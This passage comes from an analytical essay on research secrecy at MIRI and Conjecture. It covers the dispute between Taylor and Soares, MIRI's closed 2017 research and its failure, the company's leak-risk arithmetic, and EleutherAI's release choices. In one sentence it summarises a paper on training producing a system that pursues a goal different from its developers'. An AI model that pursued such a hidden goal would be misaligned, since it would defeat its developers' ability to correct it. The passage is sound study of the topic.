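Soares replied to the first post that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. He also felt she had misunderstood him in several conversations, and he remembered frequent miscommunication between them before she left. His main example was her description of a plan for using advanced AI, which he had offered without much confidence that it would work. He did not mention the rule against asking.

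Soares did address it under the second post, in a discussion that opens with a moderators' notice called *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* (2021). He called many of Taylor's claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He recalled that the push for secrecy had come from researchers who wanted to do closed research, and that a long argument followed over how much they could keep private. A project's leader could keep its results and direction private, but the list of participants was harder. If one team named its members, it might expose another team that preferred not to name its own, so the researchers debated whether each project could set its own limits. Soares remembered trying, in at least one conversation, to get everyone back to the research by telling them, more or less, to come to him if they were having trouble.

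Taylor replied that she remembered hearing about the policy from leadership at a meeting. She said she had thought it bad enough to complain, and that MIRI might have changed it as a result. She acknowledged that not everyone remembered such a policy, but said Yudkowsky had not disputed it when they spoke recently. Another participant, whose comments she had misstated twice in the same thread, thought any summary of hers would more likely than not misrepresent the speaker. He thought this was partly because she chose to report the remarks she had found most surprising or objectionable.

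The two accounts are fairly similar in how they describe the secrecy. In both, researchers could keep a project's results and direction from colleagues, the team worried that ordinary conversation would reveal who was working on what, and Soares was the person to approach. The accounts differ on whether MIRI's leaders imposed the arrangement or researchers asked for it, and on whether going to Soares was a requirement or an offer of help. Neither account quotes a written rule, and both rely on memories more than four years old.

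Taylor and Soares also disagreed about whether MIRI's leaders were keeping important knowledge from their own staff. Taylor wrote that Soares had told her the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available, had refused to explain because it would be dangerous, and had encouraged her to work it out herself. Soares thought this came from an argument about timelines, in which Taylor had said that AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes and he had replied in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing insights were already in the published literature. He denied claiming to have identified them. Taylor added his correction to her post but maintained that her interpretation had been reasonable at the time.

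Both accounts of 2017 are hard to reconcile with the closed rooms and retreats that Soares described a year later. The freedom to think that he hoped for depends on colleagues being able to hear each other's ideas. People in a closed room could speak openly with each other while keeping a project secret from other colleagues, but a researcher who has to remember who may know about which project is still guarding their speech for much of the day. Taylor could not observe whether any of these restrictions lasted into the period of the 2018 policy, and Soares did not discuss levels of access among staff when he announced that policy.

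### Secrets between colleagues

Taylor's first post started an argument about whether an alignment group should have internal secrets at all. One commenter understood why MIRI would keep a promising idea for building AGI off the public internet, where someone reckless might use it. But MIRI's staff, he argued, supposedly understood the dangers better than almost anyone. If the aim was to give such people an advantage over everyone else, they should be able to talk with each other without a designated authority's permission.

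Another commenter answered that this misunderstands the purpose of internal secrecy. Military and intelligence organizations restrict information even among people they trust, because anyone can make a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret has a 2 percent chance per year of letting it slip, independently of the others. The chance of a leak in a year is then about 4 percent if two people know the secret and about 18 percent if ten do. Keeping the group small lowers the risk without assuming that anyone is disloyal. A commenter who knew how classified work operates added that rules like the ones Taylor described are routine there.

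The calculation supports limiting access to a result that MIRI has good reason to think dangerous. It is less persuasive for early research, when nobody knows what is dangerous and the next step may depend on a colleague noticing a connection. A further comment offered the partial answer that by the time a group realizes it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to set up rules for protecting it, so practising on harmless material could make sense. That is a reason to have rules ready, but it does not show that the rules should prevent researchers from asking one another about their work.

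People inside MIRI also had quite different levels of commitment. In the summer of 2018 the institute hosted six interns and thirty summer fellows. Commenters pointed out that interns do not usually get the same scrutiny as permanent staff, and that operations staff do not need technical details. One suggested that researchers might all trust each other, while an engineer would need the trust only of the researchers they worked with, so MIRI could hire an engineer if one researcher vouched for them. The same commenter still leaned towards openness within the organization, with people's time and interests as the main limits on what they learned.

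### How Taylor judged the private research

Taylor had really liked MIRI in 2015 and 2016, despite many criticisms, but by late 2021 she believed that things had gone wrong there in 2017 and had not recovered. In the discussion under *Occupational Infohazards*, she wrote that MIRI had produced far fewer good publications since 2017. She did not believe that its private research was as good as its earlier public research.

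The number of publications is little evidence of the research's quality, because an institute that keeps most of its results private will publish less whether those results are excellent or worthless. Taylor had other reasons for her view, including MIRI's admission in 2020 that the new research had made limited progress. But she had left about when that research was beginning, and by her own account had learned almost nothing about the secret projects. She also had a personal stake in the comparison, since some of the earlier public work was hers. She acknowledged part of this, writing that she might have become disillusioned and might be overestimating how much had changed.

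One participant in the *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* discussion shared the sense that something substantial had changed at MIRI around 2017 and that something important had been lost. Another pointed to a complaint that respected colleagues had decided the world would end very soon and were making it very hard for others to check their work. This commenter had only noticed the problem second-hand at the time, but thought it had done real harm to the community. These comments support Taylor's impression that the institute became more closed, but they are not independent evidence about the quality of the research, which the commenters had not seen either.

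Taylor pointed out that MIRI's secrecy also concealed the information people would need to judge whether the secrecy was necessary. Yet secret knowledge can still be tested. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, mathematicians used private methods to win public contests, which proved they could solve the problems while keeping their methods secret. Taylor complained that people at MIRI who implied they had special knowledge never used it to win bets or persuade those who disagreed with them.

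MIRI could not easily have held such a contest for the new research. Soares had warned in 2018 that its progress had to be judged mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. This may be accurate for early theoretical work, but it means that a skeptical colleague outside the project had neither the ideas nor a demonstration to judge by, and had to decide how far to trust the people who had seen them.

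### Outside researchers and donors

The outside recipients Soares had in mind included other closed safety research groups and groups with a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a plan could fail. He did not name any group that qualified. Elsewhere in the post he praised three other dedicated alignment teams, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and recommended them as places to work. He did not say whether MIRI would trust any of them with its unpublished results.

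The announcement, Taylor's two posts and Soares's replies to her describe no case of MIRI passing a nondisclosed result to an outside group. This is fairly weak evidence that it never happened, because the announcement was about the future, Taylor had left before the policy began, and two groups sharing a result in confidence would have little reason to publicize it. Soares claimed that the policy's benefits included the possibility of selective sharing, but outsiders cannot tell whether MIRI ever shared results this way.

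Individual researchers had a clearer but demanding way to get access. Soares had invited them to get in touch or join MIRI, but they had to be in Berkeley to work on the projects it found most exciting. The summer fellowship suited mathematicians interested in the older, public programme better than programmers interested in the new one. MIRI also offered to fund, or help find funding for, any deep and truly new idea in alignment, even one unrelated to its own agenda. A researcher elsewhere could get money from MIRI, and perhaps a conversation, but would probably have had to move to California and take a job at MIRI to learn the technical details of the new work.

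Donors had less access than researchers. Axios mentioned the investor Peter Thiel and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit it linked to Elon Musk, as past funders of MIRI. Soares expected secrecy to make fundraising harder, but he did not offer donors a private look at the work. Taylor later argued that this asked too much of donors, because MIRI claimed its work could affect humanity's survival but withheld the evidence they could use to evaluate that claim. Her criticism is fair with regard to the results, but MIRI had by then published its general reasons for secrecy, which donors could judge for themselves.

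### What the public could still read

MIRI did not stop publishing, and several substantial pieces of work appeared between 2018 and 2020.

The first was the series on embedded agency by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. Textbook models usually treat an agent as separate from its environment, like a person playing a video game. A real AI system is part of the world and smaller than it, so it cannot hold a complete model of the world, and it also has to reason about itself. Its parts may also work against each other. The series organizes MIRI's open problems around these difficulties.

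Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, from 2020, describe mathematically the boundary between an agent and its environment, without assuming that this boundary is given in advance. A frame has a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair. If a driver can take the motorway or the back road, and traffic can be heavy or light, the function assigns a journey to each of the four combinations. Many frames can describe the same set of possible worlds, depending on what one counts as the agent, and the theory is about how these frames relate to one another.

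Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in the same year, deals with an agent too small to model its world accurately. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its belief over a list of hypotheses, and the standard proofs that it will learn assume that the list includes the truth. An infra-Bayesian agent can work with a set of probability distributions and choose the action whose lowest expected result across the set is highest. For example, it might know only that a coin's chance of heads is between 40 and 70 percent. A bet that costs $5 and pays $10 on heads then has an expected profit of $2 at the top of that range and an expected loss of $1 at the bottom. The agent declines the bet because it judges the bet by its worst case.

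MIRI warned readers that its public work was not representative of its research overall. Some of the public work belonged to the older programme, and some came from researchers whom MIRI supported but who were not bound by the policy. Hubinger had an exemption. Another researcher with MIRI funding said that the policy had no direct effect on them and they published the vast majority of their work, holding back mostly undeveloped early ideas. Outsiders could read little about the new foundations for optimization that Soares had been most excited about in 2018.

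Soares cared more about the confusion a paper had cleared up than about its theorems. Yet he admitted that all the papers he had written for academic publication did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what he had previously been confused about, and he apologized for it. He also said that MIRI had recently been encouraging its researchers to worry less about appealing to a wide audience in their public work.

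Outsiders could easily mistake this reticence for inactivity. In the discussion after Soares's reply to Taylor in 2021, one commenter complained that MIRI could not decide whether it was a research organization or an advocacy group. Another defended the institute with an exaggeration, answering that it was plainly not an advocacy group because it had "basically" not "said anything for the last 4 years".

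## What MIRI later said about the results

In November 2018, MIRI was confident about the research it had just decided to keep private. Nate Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and that some of his colleagues hoped it would eventually give them a way to approach every basic problem of alignment. Two years later, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI reported on the project three times in those two years, but only in general terms, so readers learned much more about its researchers' feelings than their findings.

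### From "steady and significant" to "largely failed"

MIRI first reported on the results in May 2019, in its review of 2018. It described progress on the new directions as "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, though significantly slower than it would have liked. It blamed part of the delay on the usual difficulties of software development and hoped a larger team would work faster.

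In that review, MIRI also graded its public research. Scott Garrabrant, who led the older theoretical programme, had predicted MIRI's 2018 progress in five areas on its usual scale of 1 to 5. He then scored what MIRI had published.

| Area of public research | Predicted | Scored |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models (how an agent can model a world that contains it) | 3 | 1 |
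| Robust delegation (how an agent can trust a successor or helper it builds) | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment (how to stop an agent's parts working against it) | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The published work fell short of Garrabrant's predictions in three areas and matched them in two, but more of MIRI's research had stayed private than he expected when he made them. A low score might mean that the researchers had found little, or that they had not published what they found. MIRI warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. It made no predictions for 2019 because it could not easily guess what it would disclose, so readers lost a rough but useful check on how well MIRI could forecast its own research.

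In December 2019 MIRI asked donors for $1 million. Its fundraising post, MIRI (2019), quotes Soares as saying that progress had been slower than expected but that he had "a sense of steady progress" and felt less confused each week. For example, he described noticing that order theory, the mathematics of how things rank above or below one another, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He had expected exciting results sooner and was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion and strengthening his frameworks, but he still thought the work was on a productive track and expected better results before too long.

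The purpose of the research was to become less confused, so by MIRI's own standard Soares was describing success. But a researcher who spends a year on a mistaken theory may also feel clearer every week, simply because he is becoming familiar with it. A theorem or a program that did something new would have helped to distinguish real progress from this familiarity, but the research had not produced such results.

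A year later Soares gave up on the project as MIRI's main effort. In its December 2020 report, MIRI quotes his explanation that it had "largely failed" in the sense that he and Yudkowsky did not have enough hope in it. This was partly because of its slow pace. Soares thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, and that a group moving too slowly to meet it should drop its project and look for another. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments.

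"Failed" here means that MIRI's leaders no longer counted on the work to succeed. They had not shown that its central ideas were wrong, and many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. MIRI's research leadership also remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals it had seen from anyone.

### The withheld work after 2020

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. It continued to support the 2017 projects and its older theory on a smaller scale while its leaders looked for better plans. Some people still came to do research with the institute in those years. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept and Kwa, 2023) dates Kwa's time there from September 2022 to September 2023.

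In 2023 MIRI turned to communications and governance. In a status update at the end of 2024, MIRI wrote that technical research, its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now wanted governments to suspend frontier AI research through an international effort. A year later, MIRI (2025) wrote that technical research had been its main focus until about 2022 and that it still supported a small amount. By then its two main teams were writing for the public and for policymakers. The best-known result of this work was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

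MIRI did not announce in any of these updates that it had released the withheld research or withdrawn the policy. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), published in June 2026, dealt with MIRI's finances and announced neither change. The policy may have lapsed without an announcement, since MIRI does little technical research and so has few new results to withhold. Even then, the old results would remain unpublished.

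The most direct later comment on the project came from Duncan Sabien (2025), who worked at MIRI but did not speak for its leaders. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over the past several years. The reader suggested that for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still give the hours of work, the general type of project, whether it was still running and any effect it had had. Sabien replied that he thought people somewhat overestimated how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research for that reason, he wrote, but it didn't publish exhaustive lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one, and it accepted that this would put some donors off.

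The reader then asked which projects had succeeded and which had been reasonable failures. Sabien counted the book and the older theoretical work as clear successes. His example of a failure was a "research push of 2020/2021", an ambitious project involving many people and a speculative idea. He considered it "absolutely the right bet" but said it had "resulted in (essentially) nothing", and he gave none of the particulars the reader had asked for. His dates do not quite fit the project that began in 2017 and that Soares gave up on in 2020. He may have been remembering its last phase, or a later attempt that MIRI's reports barely describe.

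If a closed project produced nothing, MIRI has less reason to keep it closed. A short account of what the team tried and where it got stuck could stop others from spending years on the same approach, which is the kind of specific safety benefit that MIRI asks for under its policy. MIRI may not have published one because Soares and others still had hope for the theory. If they thought someone else might make it work, they could regard even an account of the failure as dangerous, because it would show a capable reader which problem to solve. MIRI has not said whether it ever considered this.

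### How the 2018 predictions turned out

Soares had expected the policy to make hiring and fundraising harder, and to make research faster.

MIRI almost met its target of about ten new research staff. By December 2019, it had added eight, the top of the range it had forecast that May. A ninth was due to start in February, which would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. MIRI planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021, but it abandoned the project it most wanted them for.

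Secrecy may still have hurt recruitment, because MIRI worked hard to attract researchers and this could have hidden the effect. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists, where it could meet potential recruits who had little of its current work to read. One participant from that year joined MIRI full-time, four took internships, and MIRI thought that about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. It also spent about $170,000 on nine interns, paying more than before to attract engineers. Evan Hubinger, one of the new researchers, was exempt from the policy. MIRI did not publish how many candidates looked at the closed programme and went elsewhere.

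MIRI also kept its funding. It spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, and by its own estimate about $6 million in 2019 and slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. It went over budget in 2020 partly because it relocated staff during the COVID-19 pandemic. By December of that year, MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker; $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund; and about $1.1 million from other donors. It did not hold a fundraiser that winter and, after further support in 2021, did not need one until 2025.

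The policy may have affected who gave to MIRI, if it affected funding at all. In 2018, Open Philanthropy provided $1.4 million of the roughly $5.1 million MIRI raised, just over a quarter. In 2020, it provided more than two-thirds of the roughly $6.4 million MIRI listed. Small donors mostly have to rely on public information, whereas a large foundation can question an institute's leaders in private. But the shift could easily have other causes, since MIRI did not ask small donors for money in the winter of 2020, and cryptocurrency wealth had inflated their earlier gifts.

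When MIRI returned to public fundraising in 2025, it sought money for campaigning and policy work. The appeal raised $3.4 million, including a matching grant of $1.6 million, against a goal of $6 million. About 350 donors contributed, roughly as many as in the fundraiser that followed the 2018 announcement. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI said that the appeal and the two later gifts had together roughly tripled its reserves. These donors could see the work they were supporting, so their gifts are weak evidence of how they would have treated closed research.

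The prediction that research would go faster looks worst. MIRI first described its progress as slower than it would like, then as slower than expected, and finally as too slow to continue. But Soares was comparing the research with the same work done more openly, which nobody tried. MIRI's research could have gone faster than it would have in public and still been too slow to succeed.

The record is a slightly better test of his claim that hiring good engineers would speed up the new research. MIRI doubled its research team in two years and still found the results disappointing. This counts against the claim but doesn't refute it, because new engineers need months to learn an unusual programme, several of them arrived in 2019, and the pandemic emptied the Berkeley office in March 2020.

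### Why the research failed

Soares named three possible causes in MIRI's 2020 report: MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the domain might be inherently too hard, or the underlying theory might be flawed. He said he did not know which was responsible.

Secrecy could have contributed to some of these more than others. An outside programmer might have spotted a poor design decision in the code, and an outside mathematician might have found a flaw in the theory before MIRI spent two years building software on it. But if the problem was too hard, outside readers could not have helped much.

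The report does not assess the secrecy policy or discuss it as a possible cause. This is odd, because MIRI was thinking carefully that year about its researchers' working conditions, and could have asked them whether two years of nondisclosure had helped. During the pandemic many of them had moved to quieter, more rural places, where they lived and worked in small groups. They reported shorter feedback cycles and better experiments. MIRI was considering leaving Berkeley for good, and discussed housing, local culture and the unusual energy of research retreats.

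The failure alone is very weak evidence against secrecy, because most attempts to replace the foundations of a field fail under any rules. Suppose that 90 percent of projects this ambitious fail when researchers work in the open, and that someone thinks secrecy is equally likely to make no difference or to raise the failure rate to 95 percent. After seeing one secret project fail, that person should raise their estimate of the chance that secrecy is harmful from 50 percent to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent. The numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever failure is the likely outcome either way.

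Someone who wanted to know more would have to examine the project's code and mathematics. If the code was slow and full of errors but the mathematics was sound, the execution was probably at fault. If the code worked as intended and the resulting system was still impossible to understand, the theory would look more doubtful. Anyone can examine an open project this way, even years later, but only the people who did the work can examine MIRI's, and their own judgment is one of the things in question. They may also be the wrong people to ask whether an outsider would have seen the problem they missed.

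The closest comparison is a paper that MIRI's researchers wrote for publication during the same period. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others, describes how training might produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. In December 2019, MIRI said that producing the paper had significantly clarified its own thinking and that it was extremely happy with the research other groups had since done in response. The closed project went without that benefit. But describing a problem clearly is much easier than building new foundations for AI, and a paper on systems trained by gradient descent already had a large audience. Garrabrant had also rated much of MIRI's other public work in 2018 poorly, so publishing did not guarantee progress either.

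By the end of 2024, MIRI had decided that alignment research elsewhere was also far too slow, even though most of it was public. So in MIRI's view, publishing had not made other groups' research fast enough. A reader who thinks the rest of the field has done reasonably well might instead suspect that keeping research private had hurt MIRI.

### Whether secrecy hid the decline

Some critics of secrecy worry more about organizations decaying unseen than about lost ideas. Arthur Kantrowitz, whose essay on national security Bostrom cited, argued that closed projects are bad at correcting errors in which powerful people have a stake. A junior researcher in open science can take a dispute to a journal or conference, but in a secret project the dispute stays inside and the person with more authority tends to win. Kantrowitz thought a group with good habits could work well in secret for a short time,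 but that waste and poor judgment would later build up where outsiders couldn't see them.

MIRI looked vulnerable to this because a mistake about the new research would be especially hard to admit. Soares and Yudkowsky led the institute, had helped originate the research, and had told donors and recruits how promising it was.

MIRI publicly admitted that its 2017 research was not succeeding within about three and a half years of starting it. That is a fairly good record, since researchers with a public reputation to protect have defended failing theories for much longer, and MIRI's donors could not have detected the problem if the institute had reported steady progress for another five years. The insiders also seem to have noticed the problem themselves. MIRI credited its small rural groups with faster changes of direction, the largest of which was the decision to move away from the 2017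 research.

Outsiders were much less able to notice this. They could count only MIRI's staff and spending, and both were rising. MIRI later reported that both peaked in 2020, when it spent $7.7 million. Anyone judging by size would have thought the institute was at its strongest in the year its main project failed. A donor who read the December 2019 appeal closely would have seen that Soares was disappointed, but could not have checked whether his optimism about the following year was justified, and he had given up that optimism twelve months later.

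MIRI's leaders disclosed the decline, but secrecy hid the evidence of it from outsiders. Donors had to rely on the honesty of Soares and his colleagues, and less candid leaders could have used the same policy to conceal the same failure. Sabien's remark that MIRI staff are "pretty calibrated" about their projects' chances may well be true, but outsiders can't confirm it because MIRI has not published the forecasts.

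The case barely tests Kantrowitz's longer-term claim, because the project ended before slow decay would have had time to show. Other secret organizations provide some evidence that decline isn't inevitable. The US National Security Agency, for instance, probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers by tracking how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form, years before academics published it. But successes like that are more likely to become public than waste is, so they cannot show how well such agencies usually perform.

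### Short timelines and the value of waiting

Soares had conceded in 2018 that capability spillover would matter less if AGI was near. Developments since then have mostly favored that possibility, which he was unwilling to rely on. Developers have made their systems much more capable without new foundations for optimization. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete half the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. The figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a few minutes. Both models are large neural networks trained by gradient descent.

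MIRI's researchers had also come to expect AGI sooner. When the institute polled most of them in the autumn of 2023, their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. In 2017 they had thought there was a substantial chance that it would not arrive by 2035.

This makes it less likely that publishing the closed research would have done much harm. A theory meant to replace gradient descent would have had to compete with a method that was improving quickly and attracting heavy investment. The argument is not conclusive, because deep learning was not close to AGI in 2018, and eight years is long enough for a good idea to spread. Publishing a new method might also have changed the course of the field in ways nobody can now know.

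The concession also weakens the case for publishing. By Soares's reasoning, if timelines are short, MIRI's work would be useful mainly where it applied to deep learning, and the closed project tried to do without deep learning. Its results would then probably have been of little use to either capabilities or safety researchers. Secrecy would have done harm mainly where MIRI withheld work that did apply to neural networks, and MIRI has not said how much of that work there is.

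MIRI has changed its strategy and now campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development, which would lengthen timelines if it succeeded. Governments can enforce a halt partly by monitoring the large stocks of specialized chips that training requires. A new method that needed far fewer chips would make the halt easier to evade, and people would have many years to develop one. MIRI's original worry about spillover would therefore become more serious again under the agreement it hopes for.

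## Why Conjecture wrote an infohazard policy

Conjecture's founders turned to secrecy after working in one of the most open groups in machine learning. Connor Leahy, then the company's chief executive, and Sid Black came from EleutherAI, whose volunteers planned experiments and debugged code in chat channels that anyone could read. In its launch announcement, Conjecture said that the first AGI would probably use modern machine-learning architectures and training methods, a different route from the one MIRI had explored. MIRI feared that a new theory might eventually help other developers, but a trick leaked from Conjecture could help them almost at once because Conjecture planned to study the same kind of system as everyone else.

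### What EleutherAI released and what it held back

EleutherAI started in July 2020, half as a joke. According to EleutherAI's *Year One* (2021), Leahy suggested building a very large model on a chat server, and another member replied "this but unironically". They wanted to copy GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described in a paper but let people use only through a controlled service. The volunteers released two GPT-Neo models in March 2021, the larger GPT-J that June and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. (They had finished the GPT-Neo models months earlier and, by their own account, forgotten about them.)

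This record gave people the impression that EleutherAI released everything. Two readers of Conjecture's launch announcement asked why the company's rule looked like the opposite of EleutherAI's. Leahy replied that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything and had always weighed the pros and cons of each publication. In *Episode 3*, an Open Source Initiative podcast interview, he repeated this and added that some loosely associated groups believed in releasing everything, and that he strongly disagreed with them.

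*Why Release a Large Language Model*, EleutherAI's written case for copying GPT-3, supports him. The volunteers argued that some safety research, especially interpretability, needs direct access to a large model. They also thought more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 had happened when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. Any well-funded group could then make its own, and several already had. But they said they would not release an unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), because nobody could know what it might do. In *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper on their largest model, they accepted that releasing the model might speed up capabilities research but judged that the benefits were greater.

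Leahy has also said that EleutherAI made two capability advances before anyone else and kept them secret. It later published one of them, chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers.

The argument about the GPT-3 paper, in which the model is what Nick Bostrom called an idea hazard, also helps explain Conjecture's policy. The 99 percent figure was a guess, but anyone who believes it has to be as careful with conversation as with releases. EleutherAI could defend releasing GPT-J by saying that OpenAI had already revealed the idea, but that defense would not have applied to a new idea shared in one of EleutherAI's own public channels.

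### Why a public community struggles with infohazards

Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that anyone could join the group's server on the chat service Discord and read everything except a few channels for administration and moderation. Members held almost all their research discussion there in writing, so it stayed searchable.

The paper credits this openness with much of EleutherAI's success. Outside researchers dropped in to give advice, and members freely shared failed experiments and guesses they could only partly support, which academic papers usually leave out. Newcomers could catch up on a project by reading the old discussions. Some people with very little background in computer science became core contributors or led projects within weeks.

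The same habits leave almost no time for caution. Suppose a volunteer posts a graph showing that a small change makes a network learn faster. Other members see it immediately, suggest improvements and perhaps start a larger training run that evening. If someone realizes the next morning that the result is dangerous, the group can delete the message but cannot know who has read it. Phang and colleagues admit that EleutherAI could examine its major releases carefully but could not examine all its discussions as closely, and relied on community norms instead.

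Leahy gave this difficulty as a motive for Conjecture's policy. He thought EleutherAI had done very well at not publicizing every discovery it made, but that nobody could fully contain information in so open a place. He wanted the new default to make sharing deliberate, so that staff had time to think before deciding whether to publish. He also thought serious work on aligning existing kinds of models was almost guaranteed to turn up ways to make them more capable.

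The founders wanted to change EleutherAI's reliance on volunteers as well as its openness. Conjecture gives the need for coordinated organizations as a major reason for starting a company instead of supplying EleutherAI with more computing power. EleutherAI's volunteers could lose interest and leave, while a company can pay people and direct their work. This makes it hard to tell how much of the founders' difficulty came from working in public and how much from relying on volunteers.

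They did not fall out with EleutherAI over this. Leahy and Black still helped run EleutherAI, which kept working in the open and later became a non-profit research institute. Leo Gao, a co-author of the EleutherAI paper that urges the field to do more research in public, had given feedback on Conjecture's policy about three months earlier.

### Why Conjecture published its rules

Conjecture published its infohazard policy partly for accountability. It thought any organization training and experimenting on large models had to be extremely cautious about speeding up AGI, and it invited outsiders to hold it to that standard, writing "shame on us if we break this principle". Outsiders could notice some breaches, such as a paper on cheaper training, but they could not see whether staff followed the rules inside the company or whether the company was using them to withhold harmless work.

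Conjecture also hoped that shared rules would make it easier for organizations to work together. Researchers from two groups with similar policies could speak more freely because they would know what they could repeat and to whom, and would not have to negotiate trust each time they met. Conjecture admitted that little besides the threat of a ruined reputation enforced the rules, but it thought this was enough in a small field. However, the threat works only if people can trace a leak, which is difficult when a dozen people in two organizations know the secret.

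Conjecture also wanted to give people a draft to improve. It knew of very few attempts to turn worries about infohazards into rules that an organization could follow. Its reviewers, who included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, disagreed about some of the content or presentation. After publication, one reader asked for a follow-up in about six months so that others could learn how the policy worked out, but noted that an update might itself leak information.

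Conjecture had a reason to write the rules down even if no outsider read them. It observed that without a written policy, keeping something secret often takes effort and loses a person goodwill. It wanted secrecy to require "zero social capital", and it wanted to spare staff from having to invent a new arrangement for each secret.

### Why the policy covers only AGI capabilities

Conjecture also posted the rules without the explanatory notes, as *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). This version, too, covers only AGI capabilities. The company worried about faster progress by people who would use that progress without restraint.

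Conjecture left reputational risks out of the policy and does not explain at length why. It justified the policy's strict rules, including dismissal for deliberate leaks, by the possibility of catastrophe. A plausible reason for the exclusion is that, without a clear limit, a manager could use the same rules to hide a failed product or a quarrel among the founders. Staff would then have reason to doubt whether every other secret was justified, and outside researchers would be less willing to promise silence. Conjecture told its staff that if it ever wanted to hide other kinds of information, it should explicitly extend the policy's scope.

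The policy's narrow scope leaves gaps. Read literally, the policy does not cover an employee's discovery that a language model gives good advice on making a pathogen, although the advice is plainly a hazard in Bostrom's broader sense.

### Trust does not scale

The policy restricts what employees may tell one another as well as what they may tell outsiders. Conjecture defends this by arguing that trust does not scale, using the example of 30 people who all know the company's infohazard secrets. If each person independently keeps them with probability p, all 30 keep them with probability p³⁰. Conjecture calculates this for three values of p and uses the same formula for a silo, a small closed group that shares one secret.

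| Chance that each person keeps the secret | All 30 people keep it | All 5 people keep it | All 5 and the coordinator keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| 95% | 21% | 77% | 74% |
| 90% | 4% | 59% | 53% |

Conjecture concludes that secrets will leak if everyone in the company knows them. This conclusion is too strong for its most careful staff, who would keep the secret about three times in four. The company gives no evidence for the individual probabilities and does not say what period they cover, so the example shows only how quickly small risks add up.

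If each person has a 95 percent chance of keeping a secret, a secret that five people know has a 77 percent chance of not leaking, or 74 percent once the infohazard coordinator also knows it. The chance is only 21 percent if 30 people know it. But a company of this size will probably have several secrets. Suppose that 30 researchers form six teams of five, each with its own secret, and that a coordinator outside the teams knows all six. Each secret still has a 74 percent chance of not leaking, but the chance that none of them leaks is only 20 percent, because all 31 people must stay silent.

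Silos therefore limit how much each leak reveals, though the company is still unlikely to avoid leaks altogether. In this example, if anyone who slips reveals everything they know, an average of 4.4 of the six secrets are kept. If all 31 people knew all six, the average would be 1.2. Silos may also make each person more reliable because, as Conjecture points out, one secret is easier to keep track of than a hundred.

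All these figures assume that people leak independently of one another, which is doubtful. Conjecture expected stress and isolation to make people more likely to talk, and most of its employees relied on colleagues for the majority of their social life. A frightening project could put a whole team under strain in the same month, while a calm team might have no leaks. If leaks cluster, the chance that nobody talks is higher than the formula gives for the same individual risk. In the extreme case, where the 30 people either all keep the secret or all leak it, that chance is 95 percent, and a silo adds no protection.

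The risk of a leak grows over time. If one person has a 95 percent chance of keeping a secret for a year, and the risk is the same and independent each year, then six people have only a 21 percent chance of keeping it for five years, the same as 30 people for one year. Conjecture said that short timelines would "luckily" make this less of a problem.

Conjecture advised employees not to tell romantic partners about infohazards, however trustworthy they seemed, because everyone else on the project would then have to trust those partners too. If each of the six people in a silo told one partner, twelve people would know the secret. Assuming each person has a 95 percent chance of keeping it, the chance that nobody leaks it would fall from 74 to 54 percent.

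### The case for sharing

By this arithmetic alone, a secret is safest when only one person knows it, but Conjecture did not want to go that far. It listed several reasons for sharing information within an organization among the considerations behind its policy. Managers have to know what research is under way to direct it and check that it is useful. Teams that cannot discuss their projects may duplicate each other's work. Conjecture also worried that staff might slow one another down to look better. It at least told its staff about the benefits of sharing, which MIRI, in Jessica Taylor's account, did not.

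Silos make these benefits harder to get. Thirty researchers form 435 possible pairs, but if they work in six closed teams of five, only 60 of those pairs can discuss their secret projects. Conjecture relied on its coordinator, Leahy, to make up for some of this loss, because he would know about every project and could notice when two teams were doing the same thing.

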